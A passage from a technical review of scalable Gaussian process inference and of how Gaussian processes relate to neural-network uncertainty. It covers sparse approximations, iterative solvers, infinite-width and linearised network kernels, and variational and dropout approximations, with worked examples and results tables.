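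Memory is often a harder limit than running time, because a program that runs out of memory cannot finish. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of direct methods at around 10,000 observations.

### Inducing points and random features

Inducing-point methods summarise the data through the function's values at m chosen inputs, with m much smaller than n. They replace K with

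Q = K_XZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_ZX

where K_XZ holds the covariances between the training inputs and the inducing points, K_ZX is its transpose, and K_ZZ holds the covariances among the inducing points. Q is the part of the prior covariance that the inducing values explain. The cost falls to about nm² operations and nm stored numbers. For a million observations and 1,000 inducing points, that is 10¹² operations and 8 GB. A widely used version, the stochastic variational GP (SVGP), trains on small batches of data, so the cost of each step does not depend on n at all.

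The number of inducing points needed depends on the data. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, fitted SVGP to 10,000 noisy observations of a sum of two waves. Twenty inducing points were enough when the inputs clustered around zero, but 1,024 were too few when the same number of inputs lay on a long, evenly spaced grid.

Too few inducing points also distort the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty, in a direction that depends on the method. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (2016) compares two methods. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) adds the diagonal of K − Q back to Q, so that each training value has the right prior variance. This extra term acts like noise that varies with the input and can absorb the scatter in the data, so the fitted noise variance σ² can shrink to practically zero even when the predicted mean misses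 many of the points.

The variational method has the opposite bias. It chooses the settings that maximise

log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − tr(K − Q) / (2σ²)

where the first term is the log density of the data under a Gaussian with covariance Q + σ²I. The trace, tr(K − Q), adds up the prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained at the training inputs. Because the formula divides it by σ², a larger noise variance reduces the penalty. Suppose that the true noise variance is 0.1 and the unexplained variance averages 0.05 per observation. If there are far fewer inducing points than observations, the penalty alone raises the best-scoring noise variance to about 0.15. The parts of the function that the inducing points cannot follow also look like noise and raise it further.

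Intervals for new measurements may still have roughly the right coverage in this case, because they include the inflated noise. The epistemic variance is less reliable. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu et al., 2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which SVGP's posterior variance falls almost to zero at an inducing point in a region with hardly any data. This happens because the method treats inducing values as if they were observations. A user who relied on the epistemic variance to choose the next measurement would skip this region.

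Random features approximate the kernel instead of the data. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, one can draw m random frequencies ω and phases b, each pair defining a function cos(ωᵀx + b). The average product of these functions at two inputs, suitably scaled, approximates the kernel. The GP then becomes a linear model with m weights, which takes about nm² operations to fit.

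But m weights can express only a limited amount of uncertainty. Once many observations have determined all the weights, the variance is small everywhere, even far from the data, where the exact GP would return to its prior variance. Wenger and colleagues list this problem, known as variance starvation, among the forms of overconfidence that harm Bayesian optimisation.

### Structured and sparse kernels

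Exact inference takes much less memory and computation on some datasets. Suppose 1,000 weather stations each report on the same 1,000 days, and the kernel is the product of a covariance between stations and a covariance between days. The million-by-million matrix K is then the Kronecker product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which together take 16 MB to store, compared with 8 TB for K. Factorising the two small matrices separately gives the exact posterior, including its error bars. The method requires a complete grid, and a single missing report breaks the Kronecker structure. Lin extends the method to grids with missing values by combining it with the iterative solvers described below, and applies this to datasets with up to five million observations.

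Another option is a kernel that is exactly zero for most pairs of inputs. *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Wendland kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at a radius r₀ and stays at 0 beyond it. At half the radius, the covariance is only 0.06. If r₀ is small compared with the spread of the inputs, nearly all of K is zero, and software needs to store and process only the nonzero entries.

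Inference is then exact, but only for a prior in which distant function values are independent. Noack and colleagues relax this assumption with kernels whose radius varies across the input space, and with "bump functions" that allow covariance between chosen distant regions. Sparsity also does not remove the n² kernel evaluations, because the program has to compute each entry to determine whether it is zero.

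Their largest test used 10 million temperature readings from across the United States. A dense K for that many readings would take 800 TB. They used the plain Wendland kernel and 1,024 A100 GPUs. Each step of the search over kernel settings took 477 seconds, and they completed about 100 steps on the full data after about 500 on a subset of one million readings. They estimate that a complete run would take about a week.

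The root mean squared error was 2.851. The best competitor was the Vecchia approximation, which models each observation using only a few others, ten in this case. It reached 2.860 in 5.2 hours on a single processor core. Noack and colleagues reported no measure of uncertainty, so the experiment shows that exact inference is feasible at this scale but not that the intervals are calibrated.

They did score whole predictive distributions on smaller datasets. On 20,000 measurements of US elevation, gp2Scale with one of its kernels had a continuous ranked probability score (a proper scoring rule where lower is better) of 63.8, against 78.4 for Vecchia and 148.0 for SVGP. That dataset suits kernels whose behaviour varies from place to place, because plains and mountains differ. On eight-dimensional housing data, where points are far apart and sparse structure is harder to find, they found Vecchia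 hard to beat.

### Iterative solvers and pathwise conditioning

Software can also avoid factorising K. The posterior mean requires only the vector v that solves (K + σ²I)v = y, and an iterative solver starts from a guess and improves it. The most common one, conjugate gradients, multiplies the matrix by one vector at each step, which takes about n² operations. The program can recompute the entries of K instead of storing them, so memory grows only in proportion to n. Users typically stop when the remaining error falls below a tolerance such as 1%.

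The variance would need a separate solution for every new input. Pathwise conditioning avoids this by drawing whole functions from the posterior:

f_post(x) = f(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − f(X) − ε)

Here f is a random function drawn from the prior, f(X) is the vector of its values at the training inputs, and ε is simulated noise. The method simulates a noisy dataset from f, subtracts it from the real data, and uses the difference to correct f. Each draw requires solving one linear system, however many inputs the user wants to predict. Random features supply the prior function, but the correction uses the true kernel, so a limited number of features no longer restricts how the function responds to data.

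Lin computed the error bars from the spread of 64 draws, which estimates a standard deviation with a standard error of about 9%. He compared conjugate gradients with SVGP and with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the data at each step. Each cell in the table gives the root mean squared error followed by the average negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for both. The outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

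| Dataset (observations) | Conjugate gradients | Stochastic gradient descent | SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol (15,000) | 0.08, −1.17 | 0.13, −0.70 | 0.10, −0.71 |
| 3droad (434,874) | 0.15, 16.27 | 0.11, −0.60 | 0.49, 0.67 |
| Houseelectric (2,049,280) | 0.87, 2.07 | 0.09, −1.09 | 0.11, −0.89 |

On the small dataset, conjugate gradients reached the exact solution and did best. On the two larger ones, neither iterative solver converged within the time allowed. Conjugate gradients scored 16.27 on 3droad with a typical error of only 0.15, which indicates that the predicted spread was far too small for at least some test points. Stochastic gradient descent still did well on both measures. Lin's analysis shows that it converges quickly near the data and returns to the prior far away, with most of its error at the edges of the data.

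Iterative methods slow down when K + σ²I is ill-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue is much greater than its smallest. For a kernel with variance 1, the ratio can be as large as 1 + n/σ², so large datasets with little noise are the hardest. When Lin fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.001, conjugate gradients had an error of 3.03 on a dataset of 45,730 protein measurements, about three times the error of always predicting the average. The low noise barely affected stochastic gradient descent.

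Later work has made these solvers faster. Lin reformulated the optimisation problem so that, in one test, gradient descent could take steps up to 500 times larger, and made fitting kernel settings up to 72 times faster. Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference*, reuse the previous solution when new data arrive, which made one solver up to 19 times faster and two others about twice as fast.

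Rathore and colleagues update a large block of the unknowns at a time by approximately solving the smaller system for that block. They ran their method on 331 million observations, for which storing K would take nearly 900 petabytes. On a dataset of about two million observations, their method had lower error and better log-likelihood than both conjugate gradients and Lin's improved gradient method.

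These runs use kernel settings fixed in advance. For datasets of more than 50,000 observations, Lin's comparison used settings averaged over ten subsets of 10,000 observations each. A solver can therefore come close to the exact posterior for settings that might not best fit the full dataset.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

Computation-aware GPs add the uncertainty left by unfinished computation to the error bars. Instead of all n observations, the method uses i weighted combinations of them, which form the columns of a matrix S. The variance is

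variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ S (Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀ k(x)

and only an i × i matrix needs inverting. This is the exact posterior variance for someone who has seen only those i combinations. Seeing less data never lowers the variance of a Gaussian posterior, so for fixed kernel settings the result is never below the exact GP's variance. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, proved that the total splits into the exact variance and a computational part, and that it is a tight bound on the worst-case squared error.

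The two-point example from the background section shows the split. Suppose the method uses only the sum of the observations at x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 0, the computation-aware variance is 0.36, the same as the exact variance, because by symmetry the sum contains everything relevant to the midpoint. At x = 1, the computation-aware variance is 0.44 but the exact variance is 0.01. The extra 0.43 is the computational part, which arises because the sum does not determine the individual observations.

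Error bars that are never too narrow compared with the exact GP can still be much too wide. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, note that this happens, sometimes dramatically, when conjugate gradients supply the combinations. The combinations then depend on the outputs y, but the variance formula treats them as fixed in advance. Hegde and colleagues prove that a calibrated solver gives a calibrated GP, where calibration is averaged over functions drawn from the prior. They also construct such a method, which works best with few iterations and few test inputs. Like the proof of average coverage for exact GPs, their theorem gives no guarantee if the kernel is wrong.

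Wenger and colleagues (2024) fit the combinations and the kernel settings together, and restrict each observation to one combination to save time. On 1.8 million measurements of household electricity use, training took four and a half hours on one GPU. Accuracy and log-likelihood were almost identical to SVGP's, but the 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95%. On 391,387 road elevations, the computation-aware method was clearly better, with an average negative log-likelihood of −0.29 against 0.15 for SVGP.

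The same paper includes two datasets small enough for an exact GP, which allows a direct comparison with the approximations. On 15,642 bike-rental records, the exact GP had a negative log-likelihood of −3.47. The best approximation, a variational inducing-point method that uses all the data at every step, reached −3.02, the computation-aware method −2.44 and SVGP −2.26. The exact GP also had the smallest prediction errors, so the gap is not due to the error bars alone. A good result for an exact GP on a small dataset is weak evidence about how an approximate GP would perform on a large one.

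### Similarity between images and texts

Faster computation does not help when the kernel is a poor measure of similarity. Standard kernels depend on the distance between two inputs, which for images usually means comparing them pixel by pixel. If a white vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 40 pixels change, but if the line disappears, only 20 change. A squared exponential kernel therefore gives the image of the line a higher covariance with an all-black image than with an image of the same line shifted by one pixel.

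Distances also become less informative as the number of input dimensions grows. If each coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian, the squared distance between two random points in d dimensions has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). In two dimensions this is 4 ± 4, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, it is 1,568 ± 79, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart. A squared exponential kernel with length-scale 28 then gives most pairs a covariance between 0.35 and 0.39. With length-scale 7, nearly every covariance is effectively zero and the posterior stays at the prior. In both cases the intervals may be calibrated on average, like those of the climatological forecaster, but they are about equally wide for every new image.

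Distances between real images vary more than distances between random points because the pixels in an image are strongly related. Noack and colleagues still warn that distances collapse to a narrow range in high dimensions, and advise users to inspect them before setting the kernel's radius. They trained gp2Scale on 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits to predict the probability that a digit is a five. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of these probabilities, was 0.018, compared with 0.033 for SVGP. Always predicting the overall frequency of fives would score about 0.08, so pixel distances carry useful information here. But MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, which makes comparing pixels much easier than in ordinary photographs.

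Text has a similar problem. If the inputs are word counts, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical, so the GP has to assign them the same function value. Two sentences that express the same idea in different words may have word counts with almost nothing in common.

Fitting the kernel settings can correct some of this. For example, a separate length-scale for each input lets the model ignore irrelevant pixels. But fitting cannot create new features such as edges, shapes or the meaning of a phrase, which neural networks can learn from data. More observations would help in principle, since a new image would have closer neighbours, but the number needed grows very quickly with the input dimension. A grid with ten points along each axis has 1,000 points in three dimensions and 100 million in eight.

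The limit is therefore less severe where people already have a good numerical description of the inputs. Chemists, for example, have long encoded molecules by their structure, and Lin reports that GP regression matched state-of-the-art graph neural networks at predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins. For images and text, building the kernel from a trained neural network can give a better measure of similarity.

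## Proofs that connect neural networks to Gaussian processes

There are two standard ways to get a kernel from a neural network. A network with random weights and infinitely wide layers is a GP, and its kernel often has an exact formula. Replacing a trained network with its first-order expansion in the weights also gives a GP, whose kernel uses the features the network has learned.

### One hidden layer and the central limit theorem

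Take the one-hidden-layer network from the background section and divide its sum by the square root of the width H, the number of hidden units:

f(x) = b + (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼ·x)

Suppose the output weights vⱼ are independent with mean 0 and variance σᵥ², the bias b is Gaussian with variance σ_b², and the distribution of the hidden weights aⱼ and uⱼ is the same for every unit.

At a fixed input, unit j contributes vⱼhⱼ to the network's output, where hⱼ is the unit's output. These contributions are independent because each unit has its own weights. Each has mean zero, because vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ, and variance σᵥ²E[h²]. The sum over H units has variance Hσᵥ²E[h²], which grows without limit as the network widens. Dividing the sum by √H keeps the prior variance at σᵥ²E[h²]. By the central limit theorem, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as H grows.

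A GP also needs the values at several inputs to be jointly Gaussian. At n inputs, unit j contributes a list of n numbers. The numbers in one list depend on each other, since they share the same weights, but lists from different units are independent. The multivariate central limit theorem therefore applies, and the n function values become jointly Gaussian with covariance

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σᵥ² E[h(z) h(z′)]

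where z = a + u·x and z′ = a + u·x′ are the numbers that one random unit receives at the two inputs. Products of contributions from different units average to zero, so only the products within a unit remain.

This result is due to Neal (1994), who also described the functions these networks produce, which can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the activation function h and the prior over the hidden weights. Williams's *Computing with Infinite Networks* derives explicit covariance formulas, including one for the error function, a smooth step very similar to the hyperbolic tangent.

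The argument fails if the output weights have infinite variance, because a few units can then dominate the sum no matter how many units the network has. Neal showed that priors from non-Gaussian stable distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, lead to quite different functions.

de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, prove a version for networks with one hidden layer that drops the usual assumption of Gaussian weights. The weights only need to be independent, with mean zero and finite variance, and the network's output needs finite variance. The second condition holds for all the common activation functions, because they are either bounded or grow at most linearly.

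As stated, their theorem also allows a non-Gaussian output bias b, which cannot be right. There is only one b, so no averaging makes it Gaussian, and adding a uniformly distributed b, for example, to a Gaussian sum does not give a Gaussian. The theorem holds if b is Gaussian or absent.

These results concern the prior, but they carry over to the posterior for a fixed dataset. The likelihood depends only on the function values at the training inputs, and with Gaussian noise it is a bounded, continuous function of them. As the width grows, the network's exact posterior therefore approaches the GP's exact posterior. In the limit, the GP formulas for the mean and variance apply, and computing them takes on the order of n³ operations.

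### The ReLU kernel

The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), h(z) = max(0, z). With standard normal weights and no bias, z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with variances |x|² and |x′|² and correlation cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The expectation is then

k(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

When θ = 0, the bracket equals π and the kernel is |x||x′|/2. If the two inputs are the same, this is |x|²/2. A direct calculation gives the same result, because z is positive half the time and so the average of max(0, z)² is half the variance of z.

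When θ is 90 degrees, the bracket equals 1 and the kernel is |x||x′|/(2π), or about 0.159|x||x′|. Perpendicular inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.159/0.5 ≈ 0.32. The kernel value can also be checked directly, because z and z′ are independent and the average of max(0, z) is |x|/√(2π). When θ is 180 degrees, the kernel is zero because no unit is active at both x and −x.

Unlike the squared exponential, this kernel has a prior variance that grows with the square of the distance from the origin, and it is not a function of the distance between inputs. Without a bias, f(2x) = 2f(x), so a single noise-free observation at x determines the function along the whole ray from the origin through x, and the error bars there have zero width.

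The prior of a real, finite-width network has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For the ReLU network above with Gaussian output weights, the excess kurtosis of the output, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is 15/H. This is 1.5 with 10 hidden units and 0.015 with 1,000.

### Deeper networks

In 2018, Lee and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with many layers. The argument goes layer by layer. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the numbers that reach the second layer's units are draws from a GP with some covariance k₁. The outputs of those units then have covariance

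k₂(x, x′) = E[h(z) h(z′)], with z and z′ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance k₁

up to the weight and bias variances, and the same step repeats for each further layer. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinite one after another, while Matthews and colleagues let them grow together. Later proofs cover convolutional networks, in the limit of many channels, and transformers, in the limit of many attention heads.

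For ReLU networks without biases, each step applies the formula above to the previous layer's correlation. The table shows the correlation between the outputs at two inputs.

| Angle between inputs | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The correlations slowly approach 1 as depth increases, so a very deep network of this kind has a prior in which nearly all inputs of the same length have nearly the same output.

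### What the limit removes

The kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed before any data arrive. A network of finite width is different. Given its hidden weights, and ignoring the bias, it is a linear model in the outputs of its hidden units, which is a GP with kernel

(σᵥ²/H) Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)

This kernel is random because the hidden weights are random. A finite Bayesian network learns features in the sense that data make some hidden weights more plausible than others, which changes the kernel.

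As H grows, the average over hidden units converges to its expected value. For the ReLU network with an input of length 1, the standard deviation of k(x, x) is about 22% of its mean with 100 units and 2.2% with 10,000. In the limit the kernel k is fixed, so the data cannot change it. The network can still fit the data through tiny changes to a very large number of output weights, but the distribution of hidden units stays the same as in the prior.

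When a finite-width network has several outputs, they share the same hidden units, so examples of one task can produce features that help with another. The outputs have zero covariance because their output weights are independent, but the outputs are still dependent. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent, and data on one task no longer affect predictions for another.

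A fully connected ReLU kernel also has the similarity problem described earlier for images. The original white line and the copy shifted by one pixel have no white pixels in common, so the two images are at 90 degrees. The original and a line on the far side of the picture are also at 90 degrees, so the kernel gives both pairs the same covariance. The kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network can do better, but only because of structure its designers built in.

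### Linearising a trained network

The other bridge starts from a network that has already learned its features. Let ŵ be the trained weights, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, a vector with one entry per weight. A first-order expansion gives

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + g(x)·(w − ŵ)

This function can be as nonlinear in x as the original network, but it is linear in the weights w. A Gaussian distribution over w therefore gives Gaussian function values, as in the straight-line example in the background section.

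The Laplace approximation provides the Gaussian. It is centred at the peak of the posterior over the weights, and its inverse covariance matches the curvature of the log posterior at that peak. If each weight has a standard normal prior and the noise variance is σ², the inverse covariance for the linearised network is

A = I + (1/σ²) Σᵢ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each observation makes the weights more certain in the direction of its own gradient. The epistemic variance at a new input is g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x), and a standard matrix identity shows that this equals the GP posterior variance with the kernel

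k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

The neural tangent kernel gives two inputs a high covariance if the same changes in the weights would move both outputs. The Gaussian process's predicted mean is the trained network's own prediction. MacKay's error bars from 1992 came from essentially the same calculation. In a standard network of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training, so learned features matter only at finite width.

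The two-weight network f(x) = v·u·x from the background section shows why the linear step matters. Given one observation, y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01, it has a posterior peak near u = v = 0.995. The gradient with respect to (u, v) is (vx, ux), so the kernel at this peak is 1.98xx′. The linearised network has a slope of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is close to the exact posterior.

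If weights drawn from the same Gaussian are instead put into the original network, the slopes average 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The observation determines the product uv but barely constrains the difference u − v, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. It spreads the weights along a straight line, but the weights that fit the data lie on the curve uv = 1. The linearised network avoids this error because moving along that line does not change its output.

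The difficulty is the size of A, which has one row and one column for every weight. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has 124 million weights, so A would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Practitioners often linearise only the last layer and treat the earlier weights as known. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the vector φ(x) of features entering that layer, so the kernel becomes φ(x)·φ(x′). ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 such features, so the matrix for one output has about four million entries.

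### Uncertainty from the last layer alone

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, found no meaningful loss from treating the earlier layers as known, even though those layers hold most of the weights.

The theory compares the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels for networks with random weights, in the limit where the number of observations and the network widths grow in proportion. With a suitable prior scale, both kernels reach the best possible marginal likelihood as the widths become large relative to the number of observations.

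The exception is when there are far more observations than units in each layer. Then only the full kernel can reach the optimum. The last-layer kernel's marginal likelihood collapses as the noise goes to zero, because a linear model with, say, 2,048 weights cannot exactly fit a million arbitrary outputs. The full network has many more weights. This case is common in practice. Wilson and colleagues note that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images, about 626 for each of ResNet-50's last-layer features.

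They argue that this gap is an artefact of random weights. When they trained small networks and used each network's prediction as the prior mean, the marginal likelihood of the last-layer kernel overtook that of the full kernel on synthetic data, two image datasets and several regression datasets.

The theory is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it assumes outputs that are independent standard normal draws, unrelated to the inputs. There is no function to learn, and the best possible model predicts pure noise. The result after training has a different problem. Once the prior mean fits the training data, the data-fit term of the marginal likelihood is close to zero, leaving only −½ log |K + σ²I| and a constant. The log-determinant term is higher for kernels with less prior variance and would be highest for a kernel with almost none, so a higher marginal likelihood here is not a sign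 of better uncertainty.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Wilson and colleagues sampled from both linearised models on nine regression datasets, on image classifiers for datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last-layer version had the better average log-likelihood on seven of the nine regression datasets, although most of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

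For classification, they measured how well the variance of the predicted probability separates correct predictions from errors and from out-of-distribution inputs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the result for all layers, then for the last layer only.

| Task | Detecting errors | Detecting out-of-distribution inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.906, 0.922 | 0.896, 0.896 | 7.6 min, 34 s |
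| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.770, 0.826 | 0.792, 0.838 | 7.4 min, 33 s |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.910, 0.915 | 0.922, 0.904 | 92 min, 5 min |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.813, 0.811 | 0.796, 0.773 | 22 h, 11 h |
| Film reviews (GPT-2) | 0.842, 0.823 | not measured | 2.6 h, 16 min |

Neither version is consistently better. The largest differences are on CIFAR-100, where the last layer did better. On the film reviews, the difference of 0.019 is within the spread of five runs.

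These scores measure ranking, not calibration, because doubling every variance would leave them unchanged. In the regression tests, Wilson and colleagues scaled the variance separately for each method to minimise calibration error on held-out data. Both methods' calibration errors were close to zero, partly because of this tuning. The tests therefore support the view that the last layer is enough to show which predictions are less certain, but provide little evidence on whether it sets interval widths correctly without held-out data.

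The sampling procedure further complicates the comparison. It assumes noise-free outputs and trains each random draw of the weights until it fits the data. With 50,000 training images and 2,048 features, an exact version would normally leave no uncertainty in the last layer. Some remains because many combinations of the features hardly vary across the training set, and gradient descent, when stopped early, leaves the weights in those directions near their random starting values. The amount of uncertainty that remains depends partly on when training stops.

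Wilson and colleagues cite two papers that are less favourable. Watson and colleagues (2021) argue that the features in last-layer networks can overfit and limit the model's ability to express uncertainty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) argue that the approximation misses the uncertainty that earlier layers contribute, and build richer features from a compressed version of the full gradient. How far the first objection applies depends heavily on how the features were trained, as work on models that fit a GP and its features together shows.

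### Gaussian processes on learned features

Deep kernel learning applies a standard kernel to the features of a network:

k(x, x′) = exp(−|φ(x) − φ(x′)|² / 2)

The modeller then chooses the network's weights and the kernel settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood. The network learns which inputs are similar, and the GP supplies exact error bars given the learned kernel. But maximising the marginal likelihood protects much less against overfitting when the modeller is choosing thousands of weights than when they are choosing a length-scale and a noise level.

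Two noise-free observations, both equal to 1, show the problem. Let ρ be the prior correlation between them, and let the modeller also fit the overall scale of the kernel. With the fitted scale from the earlier formula, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Raising ρ from 0.135, its value in the two-point example, to 0.99 makes the observed data about 12 times as probable. A GP with an ordinary kernel can raise ρ only by lengthening the length-scale, which changes its predictions everywhere else and usually makes other observations less probable. A flexible network can raise ρ for exactly those pairs of inputs with similar outputs, by giving them nearly identical features. Any new input that the network maps to the same place then gets an error bar close to zero, however little it resembles the training data.

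Watson, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Linear Models with Functional Gaussian Process Priors*, studied a simpler related model, Bayesian linear regression on the 50 features of a small network. Like the last-layer method, this is a GP with an inner-product kernel, but they also used the marginal likelihood to train the features. They found that the features overfit and the model was overconfident away from the data.

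On four of five standard regression datasets, an ordinary GP had a better average log-likelihood than this model. The energy dataset is the most informative because the two models had nearly the same prediction error, 0.47 for the GP and 0.46 for a version of the other model with leaky ReLU units. The GP's log-likelihood was −0.66 and the other model's −0.91, so most of the gap must come from the predicted spread. On the concrete dataset, the model with learned features did better on both measures, which shows that a fixed kernel can also fit poorly. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, finished ordinary training of the network before computing any marginal likelihood or variance, so the features could not have been trained to shrink the error bars for a higher marginal likelihood.

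Another remedy is to stop the network from collapsing distances. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, introduces the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces a classifier's output layer with a GP that has a squared exponential kernel. SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 random features and applies the Laplace approximation to the weights on those features, so a prediction needs only one pass through the network.

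The other half of the method constrains the hidden layers. In many modern networks each layer adds a correction to its input, so that it computes x + r(x). If the correction r can never change by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then a stack of L such layers satisfies

(1 − α)^L |x − x′| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)^L |x − x′|

The lower bound prevents two different inputs from having the same features. SNGP enforces the constraint by rescaling each weight matrix during training whenever its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, exceeds a limit.

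The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, it allows the feature distance to be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the input distance. Liu and colleagues also found that convolutional layers performed best with a looser limit, and they leave open whether the bounds explain why the method works.

The constraint helped in their tests. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a language model on a dataset of requests to a chatbot, where some test requests fell outside the chatbot's 150 services. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better. The corrupted images are test photographs with added distortions.

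| Test data | Ordinary network | GP on unconstrained features | SNGP | Ensemble of 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.239 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.138 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

A GP on unconstrained features was worse calibrated than the ordinary network in three of the five tests, and its calibration error on the chatbot requests was three times as large. In a two-dimensional example, the variance of this hybrid still depended strongly on distance to the class boundary. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had discarded information that it did not need for classification but that would have identified an input as unfamiliar. Constraining the features while keeping an ordinary output layer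 also gave a higher calibration error than the ordinary network, in all five tests.

SNGP came close to the ensemble on calibration while taking about a sixth of the time per prediction on CIFAR-10. It was less accurate on the corrupted images, though, with 74.6% correct on CIFAR-10 against the ensemble's 77.9%. Like the last-layer methods, it has a distribution only over its output weights and treats the features as known. Liu and colleagues expect it to complement ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, which also average over the weights that produce the features.

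## Proofs that common approximations distort a network's uncertainty

Sampling from a network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes far more computation than ordinary training, so most users of Bayesian neural networks choose mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble instead. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that mean-field inference and dropout in networks with one hidden layer can't give the wide error bars that exact inference gives between separate groups of data.

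### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions over the weights and looks for the member q(w) with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains the unknown marginal likelihood p(D). But the log marginal likelihood splits into two parts:

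log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL( q(w) ‖ p(w | D) )

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO is higher when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

The mean-field approximation gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ. If the prior is a standard normal for each weight, the penalty is

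KL = ½ Σⱼ ( mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ² )

At each training step, the program draws a random number εⱼ for each weight, sets wⱼ = mⱼ + sⱼεⱼ, runs the network on a batch of data and adjusts both mⱼ and sⱼ to raise the ELBO. To predict, it draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. The method trains twice as many numbers as an ordinary network.

Approximating the weights as independent can make the uncertainty too small at some inputs and too large at others. Suppose the exact posterior for the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ gives each weight a variance of 1 and the two weights a correlation of 0.95. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the variance of f is 0.195 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The exact variance is 3.9 at (1, 1), which is 20 times the approximate value, and 0.1 at (1, −1), which is about half of it.

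### Monte Carlo dropout

To reduce overfitting, dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p at every training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping this random switching on at prediction time. The user runs the same input through the network several hundred times and treats the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p, which has the same effect as setting the unit's output weights to zero. It therefore defines a distribution over weights, in which each output weight is zero with probability p and equals its trained value otherwise. Training with dropout and a penalty on squared weights resembles maximising an ELBO over such distributions, although the training objective is not strictly an ELBO.

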